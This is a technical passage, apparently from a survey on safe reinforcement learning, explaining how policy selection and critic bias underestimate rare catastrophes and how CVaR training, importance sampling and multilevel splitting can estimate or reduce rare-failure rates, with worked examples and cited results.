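Suppose a policy causes a catastrophe in one of every 1,000 episodes, ten times the rate in the running example, so that its expected cost is 1,010. It completes 1,000 clean episodes with probability

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

Now let a developer train 20 such policies and test each on its own 1,000 episodes. About seven pass on average, and the probability that at least one passes is

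$$1-(1-0.37)^{20} \approx 0.9999.$$

The developer almost certainly ends up with a policy whose record shows an average cost near 10.

Testing many policies also weakens the confidence bound. A single policy with a catastrophe rate of 0.3%, the bound for 1,000 clean episodes, passes only 5% of the time, but at least one of 20 such policies passes 64% of the time. To restore 95% confidence, each test must have a false-pass rate of 0.25%, which raises the bound for $n$ clean episodes from roughly $3/n$ to $6/n$. Doubling the test episodes, a modest increase, would offset this, and even a million candidates would only raise the bound to about $17/n$. But this calculation assumes separate candidates, whereas an algorithm that keeps adjusting a policy against the same episodes is in effect choosing among all the policies it could have reached.

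The selection is stronger when unsafe policies earn more reward. Suppose ten of the 20 policies never cause a catastrophe and earn a reward of 100, while the other ten take a shortcut that earns 110 and causes a catastrophe once in 1,000 episodes. Each shortcut policy has a 63% chance of failing its test, but there is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten passes. If one does, a developer who keeps the passing policy with the highest reward will choose a policy that takes the shortcut.

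Smith and Winkler (2006) described the general effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Even when every estimate is unbiased, the option with the best estimate turns out worse than its estimate on average. In their illustration, quoted in the online encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

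For costs, the argument takes one line. The lowest estimate in a set cannot exceed the estimate for any particular policy $\pi$, so its expected value cannot exceed $J_C(\pi)$ for any $\pi$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_\pi \hat{J}_C(\pi)\Big] \le \min_\pi J_C(\pi).$$

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias for any decision that minimises an average over data, and relates it to overfitting. Rare catastrophes make the bias worse than normal errors would. A normal error is as likely to be too high as too low, whereas most samples underestimate the cost of a rare catastrophe and a few greatly overestimate it, and selection discards those high estimates. Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which here would need a prior for a catastrophe that the data do not contain.

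Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, measured the effect for constraints, though in design problems rather than reinforcement learning. An optimizer had to find the cheapest design that satisfied a learned approximation of a constraint, such as minimum pressure in a water network. To allow for errors in the approximation, they added a safety margin large enough to cover about 90% of randomly chosen designs, but it barely reduced violations among the designs the optimizer returned. In the water network, 50.7% of these violated the true constraint without the margin and 48.5% with it. Results for two chemical plants were similar.

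In a second experiment on the two plants, the margin covered at least 89.5% of random designs in all 30 runs, but as few as 17% of the designs the optimizer returned. Cheap designs tend to lie near the constraint's boundary, but a poor approximation everywhere near that boundary does not fully explain the gap. When Thind and colleagues tested random designs equally close to the boundary, the margin covered them better than the returned designs in almost every run, by 12 to 70 percentage points. When they added a penalty that pulled the optimizer away from the boundary, coverage rose to 100% in 28 runs.

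They also constructed a case in which a margin has exactly its stated coverage of random points, yet the share of returned decisions that violate the constraint can be anything from 0 to 100%. A design consists of two numbers, $u$ and $v$, each between 0 and 1. The true constraint is $u+v\le 1$, but the learned one is $v \le 1$, so its error is $u$. A margin $q$ tightens the learned constraint to $v \le 1-q$ and covers every design with $u \le q$. Every objective rewards large $v$, so the optimizer always chooses $v = 1-q$. If the objective also rewards large $u$, the optimizer chooses $u=1$, which violates the true constraint. If it rewards small $u$, the optimizer chooses $u=0$, which satisfies it. The violation rate is therefore the share of objectives that reward large $u$. Because an average error rate over random cases does not show that a case selected by an optimizer is safe, a final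 safety test needs episodes that played no part in the selection.

The same bias arises inside a single training run when a critic supplies the cost estimates. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, explain that an algorithm whose policy exceeds the cost limit changes it towards actions with low predicted cost. Some of those predictions are low only because of error. If $Q_C(s,a)$ is the true future cost of action $a$ in state $s$, and the critic's error $\epsilon_a$ averages zero for each action, then

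$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a\big(Q_C(s,a)+\epsilon_a\big)\Big] \le \min_a Q_C(s,a).$$

The critic then uses its own low predictions as targets for earlier states, which spreads the error. Gao and colleagues compared critics' predictions with average costs over 1,000 episodes and found that the critics consistently underestimated costs, both in constrained policy optimization and in the method of Stooke and colleagues. But if a catastrophe occurs in 1 of every 10,000 episodes, a sample of 1,000 would contain none about nine times out of ten, so the bias they measured concerns frequent costs. The error for rare costs could be much larger.

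Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the policy update and the multiplier update both depend on the cost estimate. An estimate that is too low makes a dangerous action look acceptable and also lowers the penalty. They found that off-policy methods, which reuse episodes from earlier policies, significantly underestimate cost. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) still names this underestimation as a cause of constraint violations.

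The usual remedy is pessimism. Wu and colleagues allow for uncertainty in the cost estimate, *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) trains several critics and uses an upper confidence bound on their predictions, and Vignola and colleagues require the policy to meet its limit in every one of several sampled models of the environment. Pessimism reduces the advantage of a policy whose cost was underestimated by chance. But the allowance for uncertainty usually depends on how much the models disagree, and critics that all learned from episodes without a catastrophe may all predict similar costs that are far too low.

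### How success removes the evidence

An algorithm that has learned to avoid a catastrophe may later forget how, because avoiding it removes the examples from the training data. Suppose early policies cause a catastrophe in one of every 100 episodes, and the algorithm trains on its most recent 1,000 episodes. About ten of those episodes contain a catastrophe. If training reduces the rate to 1 in 10,000, then once newer episodes have replaced the old ones, there is about a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 contains a catastrophe.

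*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) gave an early account of how deep Q-networks can forget catastrophes. These neural networks predict the future reward of each action and learn from a store of past experience. Once catastrophic episodes leave the store, a network can forget what it learned from them. Its predictions for catastrophic states then drift, and the policy may visit those states again. A huge penalty for catastrophes does not prevent this, because the penalty leaves the store along with the episodes that contained it.

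Adventure Seeker is a deliberately simple game that demonstrates the problem. A player moves left or right on a hill and earns more reward higher up, but falls off at either edge. The best policy is to climb to a certain height and turn back. The network quickly learned a good policy, but with continued training it switched to always moving uphill and kept falling off periodically. In Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the network settled into a constant rate of failures, although a perfect policy would never drop the pole.

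Intrinsic fear, a proposed remedy, adds a second network that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. After each catastrophe, the algorithm permanently stores the preceding states as dangerous. The second network trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, and the algorithm subtracts a multiple of the predicted probability from the reward. In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Just training the original network on more of the catastrophic states did not help.

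Agents earned more reward in all three Atari games, but in Seaquest they had about as many catastrophes as before. In Cart-Pole, some agents with a warning distance of five steps kept failing because five steps were too few to recover, so Lipton and colleagues used 20. Training the network on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states also makes its output greatly overstate the probability of a rare catastrophe. That may be useful in a penalty, but it makes the output unsuitable as an estimate of the true rate.

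Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, use a list instead of a prediction. Their algorithm records every combination of state and action that proved catastrophic and forbids it from then on for all agents that share the list. An exact list guarantees that no agent repeats a recorded mistake. However, it requires a finite set of distinct states, since the same state almost never recurs in a continuous environment, and someone must identify the action responsible, which may have come many steps before the accident. A learned version could cover similar states, but could also allow the same mistake twice. To save memory, the paper suggests deleting mistakes that agents seldom encounter, which would let agents repeat rare catastrophes.

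Gao and colleagues' 2025 method also keeps a memory of unsafe states. It adds a cost to states that resemble them, and adjusts the size of this cost to correct the critic's bias. On eight simulated tasks, the method reduced violations, earned about as much reward as competing methods, and brought the critic's bias close to zero. Adding a fixed cost everywhere worked less well, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. But to stay relevant to the current policy, the memory holds unsafe states from the previous round of training, so it would soon lose a catastrophe that the policy had learned to avoid. All these memories also begin empty, so they cannot prevent the first catastrophe.

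### Training on the worst episodes

Switching the training objective from the average to CVaR seems a natural way to give rare events more weight. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, showed why the standard method can fail. They studied agents that maximise the average reward of their worst episodes, without a separate cost limit. As before, $\tau = 1-\alpha$ is the tail share. The method runs $N$ episodes, finds the reward $\hat{q}$ that marks off the worst $\tau N$ of them, and changes the policy in the direction

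$$\frac{1}{\tau N}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat{q}} (R_i-\hat{q})\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}).$$

All other episodes are excluded. With the batches of 400 that Greenberg and colleagues used, CVaR leaves 20 episodes at level 0.95 and four at level 0.99. The episode exactly at $\hat{q}$ contributes nothing, so only 19 and three episodes contribute, respectively.

The discarded episodes include the best ones, and an agent can't learn a good strategy from episodes that never enter the update. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". It becomes permanent if the worst episodes all have the same reward. Then $R_i - \hat{q}$ is zero for each of them, the whole update is zero and the policy stops changing. They proved that if the worst share $\beta$ of a policy's episodes have identical rewards, and $\beta$ is larger than $\tau$, the probability of escaping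 this state within $n$ updates is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\tau)^2}.$$

For $\tau = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.25$ and batches of 400, the chance of escape in a million updates is about 1 in 80 million. Larger batches reduce this chance further because they locate the worst 5% more accurately.

A maze experiment illustrates the result. An agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses a point per step, up to 32. The short path passes a guard post. In 20% of episodes a guard is there and takes an average of 32 points, so the expected loss to the guard is 6.4 points. The detour loses more than that, so the short path has the higher average reward, but the long path is better by CVaR at level 0.95. An agent trained with the standard CVaR method learned to avoid the guard, and by about the fifteenth batch up to half of its training episodes reached the target by the long path. None of those episodes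 was among the worst 5%. The worst episodes reached neither guard nor target and all had a reward of −32, so most updates were zero and the agent never learned to take the long path.

Greenberg and colleagues' method, CeSoR, combines two changes. The first introduces risk aversion gradually, starting with all episodes and narrowing to the worst fraction $\tau$ over the first 80% of the updates. The second makes risky conditions more frequent, which requires a simulator with adjustable settings, such as the guard's probability and average payment. After each batch, the algorithm shifts the next batch towards the settings that went with the worst episodes, and importance weights correct for the altered frequencies. A fixed share of episodes, 20% in most experiments, keeps the original settings in case the risky conditions change as the agent learns. If the algorithm could sample exactly from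 the worst $\tau$, the variance of the update would fall to at most $\tau$ times its former value, which is at least a twentyfold reduction when $\tau = 0.05$. The actual gain is smaller because adjustable settings can only approximate that distribution.

In the maze, the agent found the long path only when training combined gradual risk aversion with riskier conditions. With gradual risk aversion alone, it learned the short path because early training favoured a high average return, and with riskier conditions alone, it still failed to find the long path.

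| Task | CVaR level | Risky event | Standard CVaR method | CeSoR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.95 | Guard present in 20% of episodes | Did not learn to reach the target | Took the long path |
| Following an erratic driver | 0.99 | Emergency braking in about 4% of episodes | Worse CVaR than an agent trained on the average | CVaR cost 28% lower than the other methods |
| Allocating servers | 0.99 | Sudden peak in demand about once in 72 episodes | Kept 8 servers running at all times | Kept 5 and added more at peaks |

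In the driving task, the agent trained on average reward occasionally collided, while the CeSoR agent had no collisions in its tests. These gains are substantial, but the risky events were common enough that most batches of 400 contained several.

*Return Capping* (2025) revisits the same weaknesses and identifies a limit of the 2022 remedy. If the policy with the best average differs greatly from the one with the best CVaR, training that starts with the average can get stuck at the first. Its alternative keeps every episode but caps rewards above a threshold $\nu$. When $\nu$ marks off the worst $\tau$ of episodes,

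$$\mathbb{E}[\min(R,\nu)] = (1-\tau)\,\nu + \tau\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid R\le\nu],$$

so for a suitable fixed threshold, improving the capped average improves the average of the worst episodes. Successful episodes still show the algorithm which actions reach the threshold, although it no longer distinguishes between degrees of success beyond it.

Capping makes better use of the episodes in a batch, but it can't help CeSoR learn about a catastrophe that the batch doesn't contain. In the running example, 96% of 400-episode batches contain no catastrophe. Given such a batch, CeSoR would shift its simulator towards the settings that produced the highest-cost ordinary episodes, perhaps those with costs of 19 or 20. This helps it sample a catastrophe only if the same settings also make one more likely.

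## Importance sampling and multilevel splitting

An evaluator with a simulator can often estimate a 1-in-10,000 catastrophe rate with far fewer than the million episodes that plain sampling needs. Importance sampling makes the conditions that lead to failure more frequent, then corrects the estimate for the change. Multilevel splitting keeps the true conditions but repeatedly restarts the episodes that have come closest to failure.

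### The importance-sampling estimator

Let $x$ stand for everything random in an episode, and let $P(x)$ be its true probability. The evaluator draws $x$ from a proposal distribution $q(x)$ instead. The quantity of interest, $f(x)$, is either the episode cost or a function that equals 1 if the episode fails and 0 otherwise. The estimator is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,f(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)},$$

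where $w(x)$ is the importance weight. A condition that the proposal makes ten times as common has a weight of one tenth. The estimator is unbiased because

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w(x)f(x)] = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x) = \sum_x P(x)f(x) = \mu,$$

provided that $q(x)$ is above zero wherever $P(x)f(x)$ is. CeSoR, the method of Greenberg and colleagues, uses the same weights in training.

Suppose the catastrophe in the running example occurs exactly when there is a sensor fault, which happens in 1 of every 10,000 episodes. The evaluator sets the simulator to produce the fault in half of all episodes. Each episode with a fault then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and each episode without one has a weight of about 2. With 1,000 episodes, the estimated catastrophe rate has a relative error of about 3%, compared with 316% for plain sampling. The standard error of the estimated expected cost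 falls from 316 to about 3. The true expected cost is 110, so the evaluator can be confident that the policy exceeds its limit of 25.

The gain depends on the choice of proposal, through the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_x \frac{P(x)^2 f(x)^2}{q(x)} - \mu^2\right).$$

The sum becomes large if $q$ is small somewhere that $P(x)f(x)$ is not. The best proposal is therefore proportional to $P(x)f(x)$:

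$$q^*(x) = \frac{P(x)f(x)}{\mu}.$$

Every weighted sample $w(x)f(x)$ then equals $\mu$, so the variance is zero and one episode gives the exact answer. For a failure probability, $q^*$ is the true distribution restricted to episodes that fail. For the expected cost in the running example, $q^*$ would produce a catastrophe in 91% of episodes. But Eshra and Papakonstantinou (2025) point out in *Gradient-Free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* that the formula for $q^*$ contains $\mu$, the number the evaluator wants to find. It also requires knowing in advance which episodes fail, so practical methods can only approximate $q^*$.

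### What an evaluator can alter

The probability of an episode is a product of the probabilities of its starting state, the policy's actions and the environment's responses:

$$P(x) = P(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Any factor that the evaluator leaves unchanged appears in both $P(x)$ and $q(x)$ and cancels from the weight, so the evaluator needs to know only the probabilities of the factors it changes.

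The simplest option is to change the starting state. Everything after the start follows the simulator's usual rules, so the weight is a single ratio. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) does this for a car braking behind another and for a small quadcopter.

Changing the disturbances during an episode gives the evaluator more control. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats the environment as an opponent that chooses, for example, how another car drives or what errors occur in a lunar lander's controls. The evaluator must know the true probability of each choice, but doesn't need to know the physics that turns that choice into the next state.

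If the policy chooses partly at random, the evaluator can also alter the policy's action probabilities. These are easy to obtain because the policy is software, and the environment's probabilities cancel in the importance weights. However, this makes failures more frequent only if the policy's random choices contribute to them, so it would not produce more sensor faults.

An error in an assumed probability biases the estimate. If the sensor fault occurs once in 5,000 episodes but the evaluator assumes once in 10,000, the estimated catastrophe rate will be half the true rate, however many episodes the evaluator runs.

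### Weights over a long episode

When a proposal alters every step, the episode's weight is the product of the step weights,

$$W = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} w_t.$$

Each step weight averages 1 under the proposal, so the average of $W$ is also 1. Its variance can still be enormous. If the steps are independent and the squared weight of each averages 1.05, a mild alteration, then after 200 steps

$$\mathbb{E}[W^2] = 1.05^{200} \approx 17{,}000.$$

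If the logarithm of each step weight follows a normal distribution, half of all episodes have a weight below 0.008. Most of the sample then contributes almost nothing to the estimate, and a few episodes with very large weights determine it. Those episodes may be as hard to sample as the original catastrophe.

A common summary of this problem is the effective sample size,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2},$$

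which equals $N$ if all the weights are the same and approaches 1 if a single weight dominates. With an average squared weight of 17,000, even 10,000 episodes can have an effective sample size in the low single digits.

Altering only a few steps can limit the growth, because each unaltered step has a weight of exactly 1, and so can weighting states instead of whole paths. *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) tests state weighting on a simple network of two queues, estimating how often the total number of waiting jobs exceeds a threshold. A standard method that multiplies weights along each path had a relative error of 57% for an event with a probability of about 5 in 10 billion, and 324% for an event about 300 times rarer.

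Their alternative method weights each state by how often it occurs in the true network relative to the altered one. A neural network learns this ratio from the requirement that the ratio stay consistent from one step to the next. The relative error was between 19% and 47% across the same range of events. But the method estimates long-run frequencies in a system that runs indefinitely, and the neural network failed to learn the correct ratio under some settings of its training objective. A formula for the true probability exposed these failures for this queue, but such a formula would rarely be available for a trained policy.

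### Learning a proposal

The cross-entropy method builds a proposal in stages. It starts with a family of distributions $q_v$, such as normal distributions with different means, and looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal. As Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, show, minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, means maximising

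$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\mathbf{1}\{x\ \text{fails}\}\,\ln q_v(x)\big].$$

In other words, the method fits $q_v$ to the failing episodes. Since the first batch may contain none, it begins with episodes that came close:

1. Run a batch of episodes under the current proposal and rank them by a severity score, such as how near a car came to a collision.
2. Keep the worst 10%, or every failure if more than 10% fail.
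3. Choose new parameters $v$ that maximise $\sum_i w(x_i)\ln q_v(x_i)$ over the episodes kept.
4. Repeat until the kept episodes are all failures, then draw a fresh batch from the final proposal and compute the importance-sampling estimate.

Suppose an episode fails when a gust of wind, drawn from a standard normal distribution, exceeds 4. This happens about 3 times in 100,000. The proposal is a normal distribution with an adjustable mean. The worst 10% of gusts in the first large batch lie above 1.28 and average about 1.75, so the mean moves to 1.75. The next two updates move it to about 3.3 and 4.2. With 1,000 episodes drawn from this last proposal, the estimated failure probability has a relative error of about 7%. Plain sampling would need about seven million episodes for the same accuracy.

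In a Markov decision process, a proposal can also respond to events during the episode. Frank, Mannor and Precup studied this setting in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (2008), assuming a simulator in which the evaluator can raise the probability of rare events while learning the value of a policy. Xu and colleagues extended adaptive importance sampling to large and continuous state spaces. Their starting point is the probability $v(s)$ of eventual failure from state $s$. If disturbance $e$ leads to state $s'$, the ideal proposal is

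$$q(e\mid s) = P(e\mid s)\,\frac{v(s')}{v(s)},$$

where $v$ equals 1 once the failure has happened. This makes a disturbance more common if it raises the chance of failure. The step weight is $v(s)/v(s')$, so multiplying along an episode gives

$$\frac{v(s_0)}{v(s_1)}\times\frac{v(s_1)}{v(s_2)}\times\cdots\times\frac{v(s_{T-1})}{1} = v(s_0).$$

Every intermediate term cancels, so long episodes need not have unstable weights if the proposal accounts correctly for the danger at each step. But the formula again depends on the quantity being estimated.

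Their method, accelerated policy evaluation, learns $v$ and the proposal together as the simulation runs. Xu and colleagues prove that it converges when there are finitely many states and actions. In a small grid world with a failure probability of about 0.4%, it settled on the right value after an average of 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for plain sampling. They also tested a version for continuous states on a car making a left turn across traffic, with a crash probability of 1.7 in a million. It settled after about 1,000 episodes, whereas plain sampling would need about 1.8 million for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. The estimates from five runs averaged 2.8 in a million with a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million, so they give the order of magnitude but not a precise rate.

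Proposals become harder to fit as the number of random inputs grows. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) uses a mixture of normal distributions, each with only a few directions of strong variation, which greatly reduces the number of parameters. The paper fits this proposal by the cross-entropy method and tests it on five problems with 40 to 202 inputs and failure rates of 6 to 10 in 10,000. The average estimate was within 3% of the true rate on four of the five, and estimates varied by only 2 to 3% between runs. Each run used 30,000 samples. With that many samples, plain sampling has a relative error of about 19%.

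The fifth problem involved an F-16 fighter whose automatic system must pull it out of a dive while its sensors drift. The method's estimates averaged 49% too low and varied by 62%, although each run used about 69,000 samples. Plain sampling, which just runs the simulator, would have had a relative error of about 15% with the same number of samples, so the method did worse on this problem.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to evaluate a policy for a four-legged robot in simulation. At each step, the simulator can place one of 10,000 bumps or hollows in the robot's way. A learned model scores how dangerous each one is in the robot's current situation. If the highest score passes a cutoff, the proposal distribution favours dangerous terrain. Otherwise it leaves the terrain probabilities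 unchanged, which keeps many of the step weights at 1.

About 120,000 episodes gave an estimated failure rate of 3.58 in 10,000. Plain sampling would produce about 43 failures in that many episodes, whereas the altered terrain produced at least 681. After further training, a system that switched between the original policy and a specialist for dangerous situations had an estimated failure rate of 1.47 in 10,000. He and colleagues also used weighted trials for a real robot arm that picked up a banana. The 50 trials had an effective sample size of 12.44, and the original policy's estimated failure rate was 11.2%, with a 95% interval of 6.2% to 16.7%.

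Using a learned danger score carries a particular risk here, because the same model guides the training, the switching and the evaluation. If it underrates some dangerous terrain, training may neglect that terrain and the evaluation will seldom sample it. (Other methods build the proposal from a general failure predictor or, for language models, from an altered copy of the model under test.)

### When the proposal misses a failure

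Suppose the 1-in-10,000 catastrophe can happen through failure A, with probability 1 in 100,000, or failure B, with probability 9 in 100,000. An evaluator has learned a proposal that produces A in half of all episodes but B in only one in a million.

A sample of 10,000 episodes contains about 5,000 examples of A, each with a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. Their contribution to the estimate is

$$\frac{5{,}000 \times 0.00002}{10{,}000} = 0.00001,$$

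or 1 in 100,000. The sample contains no example of B 99% of the time. The estimate then has an apparent relative error of 1% and misses 90% of the risk. In the running example, the evaluator would estimate an expected cost of about 20, comfortably below the limit of 25, when the true value is 110.

The other 1% of samples make the estimator unbiased. One example of B has a weight of 0.00009/0.000001 = 90, which raises the estimated failure rate to about 0.9%, or 90 times the true rate. The true relative error, averaged over all possible samples, is about 900%. Plain sampling with 10,000 episodes has a relative error of 100% and a 59% chance of finding at least one example of B.

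Effective sample size does not reveal the problem. Half the weights are about 2 and the other half are close to zero, so the effective sample size is about 5,000. For the 5,000 observed failures alone, it is also 5,000, because their weights are identical. The formula uses only the sampled episodes, so it cannot account for the large weight that an example of B would have had. Checking that all the weights average 1 doesn't help either, because leaving out B lowers that average by only 0.00009, while the sampling error is about 0.01.

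The same kind of failure occurs in practice. In left-turn tests by Xu and colleagues, a cross-entropy method produced more crashes than accelerated policy evaluation but estimated a crash rate of almost zero. This happened even in an easier version with a true rate of 6.3%, and the estimate showed no measurable spread across five runs. Xu and colleagues suspect that the proposal distribution had concentrated on only some of the ways to crash.

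Kruse and colleagues had similar results with ordinary normal mixtures, whose many parameters are hard to fit in high dimensions. These mixtures, fitted by the cross-entropy method, missed more than 99% of the failure probability on all five problems. On the F-16 they produced only aerodynamic stalls and no ground collisions. They nevertheless scored higher on average than the low-rank mixtures on a measure of how well the proposals covered known failures. That measure compared the sensor disturbances rather than the resulting flights.

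Repeated runs can also agree closely on a wrong estimate. Gao and Karniadakis tested an improved cross-entropy method on a two-dimensional problem with three separate failure regions, one of them easy to miss. In the hardest version, the average estimate was wrong by 24%, while estimates varied by only 7% from run to run. Doubling the number of components in the proposal increased the error to 31%. Their own method starts with a heavy-tailed distribution that explores more widely, and it removes unnecessary components as it learns. It reduced the error to 8%, although its estimates varied by 15% from run to run.

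### Mixing in the true distribution

A defensive mixture protects against the worst effects of a bad proposal. With probability $\rho$, the evaluator draws an episode from the true distribution, and otherwise from a learned distribution $s(x)$:

$$q(x) = \rho P(x) + (1-\rho)s(x).$$

Since $q(x)$ is at least $\rho P(x)$, no weight can exceed $1/\rho$. For rare failures, the variance is therefore at most about $1/\rho$ times that of plain sampling, however poor the learned distribution is.

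Setting $\rho = 0.5$ in the two-failure example raises the probability of drawing B from 1 in a million to about 46 in a million and lowers its weight from 90 to about 2. The true relative error drops from 900% to about 133%, but a sample of 10,000 episodes still contains no example of B about 63% of the time.

The limit has to apply to the weight of the whole episode. In the terrain sampler of He and colleagues, the proposal at each altered step includes a 1% share of the original uniform distribution. This limits one step's weight to 100, but two altered steps can give a weight of 10,000. To keep the limit at $1/\rho$, the evaluator must choose at the start of an episode whether to use the true distribution throughout. Gao and Karniadakis add a heavy-tailed component that helps the search, but its share shrinks towards zero by the final stage, so it does not guarantee bounded weights in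 the final estimate.

Bounded weights make a valid confidence bound possible. The exact binomial bound doesn't apply, because weighted failures are no longer simple zeros and ones. Dietrich and colleagues instead adapt an empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the variance observed in the sample. With 95% confidence, the true failure probability $p$ satisfies

$$p \le \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln 40}{N}} + \frac{7\ln 40}{3(N-1)}\,w_{\max},$$

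where $\hat p$ is the importance-sampling estimate, $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes and $w_{\max}$ is $1/\rho$. The last term allows for the possibility that the observed variance is too small because something is missing from the sample.

In the two-failure example with $\rho = 0.5$, a sample of 10,000 episodes without B gives an estimate of 0.001% and an upper bound of about 0.17%. The true rate is 0.01%, so the bound holds, whereas the ordinary standard error was badly wrong. Almost all of the bound comes from its last term, which depends on the number of episodes and the largest possible weight, so finding more examples of A does not reduce that term.

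To meet the cost limit in the running example, the catastrophe rate must be at most 1.5 in 100,000. The last term of the inequality alone requires about 1.15 million episodes to show this, compared with 200,000 clean episodes under plain sampling. Part of the difference arises because the inequality is loose, but even a perfect bound would need about 400,000 episodes, because a failure that the learned distribution never produces can appear only in the share $\rho$ of episodes that come from the true distribution. Importance sampling therefore cannot rule out an unsuspected kind of failure in fewer episodes than plain sampling, unless the evaluator already knows that no such failure exists.

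Importance sampling has the advantage of measuring known failures precisely, as the tests by Dietrich and colleagues show. In the braking scenario, 0.845% of starting conditions led to a collision. The error of their bound shrank roughly in proportion to $1/N$, while the error of the plain sampling bound shrank at the usual $1/\sqrt{N}$ rate. For the four-rotor aircraft, the true failure rate was 1.37%. With a million samples and 99.9999% confidence, their bound was 1.38%, against 1.43% for plain sampling. They drew only 15% of those samples from the learned failure region, because it did not include every failure. Failures were fairly common in both systems, so the last term had little effect, but it would dominate at failure rates thousands of times lower.

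### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting replaces one very small probability with several moderate ones. The evaluator chooses a severity score and a series of levels that end in failure. If $L_k$ is the event that an episode reaches level $k$, then

$$p = \mathbb{P}(L_1)\,\mathbb{P}(L_2\mid L_1)\cdots\mathbb{P}(L_K\mid L_{K-1}).$$

For a self-driving car, the levels might be distances of 5 metres, 2 metres and 1 metre from another vehicle, and finally contact. The evaluator runs a batch of episodes and saves the simulator's state whenever the car first comes within 5 metres. The next batch restarts from those saved states with fresh randomness, and the evaluator records the share of episodes that come within 2 metres. Multiplying the shares from all the levels gives an estimate of the failure probability.

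This version requires a simulator that can save and restart an episode, but it needs no probability formulas and has no importance weights that could grow. If random inputs at the start determine the whole episode, a restart would only repeat it. The evaluator instead makes small random changes to the inputs of episodes that reached a level and keeps a change only if the new episode also reaches that level. Markov chain Monte Carlo controls these changes so that the resulting inputs follow the true distribution restricted to inputs that reach the level. Engineers often call this form of splitting subset simulation.

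Suppose there are six levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1, so that the failure probability is one in a million. With 1,000 independent episodes at each level, the squared relative errors approximately add up:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{1-0.1}{1{,}000\times 0.1} = 0.054.$$

The relative error of the final estimate is the square root of its relative variance, about 23%. Plain sampling would produce 0.006 failures on average in 6,000 episodes, and would need about 18.5 million episodes to reach the same relative error. For an event a thousand times rarer, splitting would reach that error with nine levels instead of six and about 2.25 times as many episodes in total, while plain sampling would need a thousand times as many.

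These figures describe an ideal case. Episodes that restart from the same state are correlated, so 1,000 episodes at a level provide less information than 1,000 independent ones.

At the 2020 NeurIPS conference, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, presented a smoother alternative. Instead of discarding every episode below a level, it gives each set of inputs the score

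$$g_k(x) = P(x)\,e^{-b_k m(x)},$$

where $m(x)$ is the margin by which the episode avoids failure, or zero if it fails. The number $b_k$ starts at zero, which gives the true distribution, and increases until failures make up a large share of the samples. If $Z_k$ is the total of $g_k$ over all inputs, the method estimates each ratio using samples from both neighbouring stages:

$$\frac{Z_k}{Z_{k-1}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{k-1}\big[\sqrt{g_k/g_{k-1}}\,\big]}{\mathbb{E}_k\big[\sqrt{g_{k-1}/g_k}\,\big]}.$$

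The estimated failure probability is the product of these ratios and the share of failures in the last stage. The estimate is more accurate when neighbouring distributions overlap, so a neural network transforms them to make them more alike. The method also uses the gradient of the safety margin to move samples towards failure.

Sinha and colleagues compared the methods on six systems with equal simulation budgets, repeating each test ten times.

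| System | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic problem | 3.6 in a million | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| Mountain car | 16 in a million | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, first design | 23 in a million | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, second design | 240 in a million | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Car racing, first policy | about 25 in a million | 104% | 101% | 48% |
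| Car racing, second policy | about 9.5 in a million | 98% | 90% | 35% |

*The last three columns give relative error, as the square root of the relative mean-square error. The racing figures include only variation between runs.*

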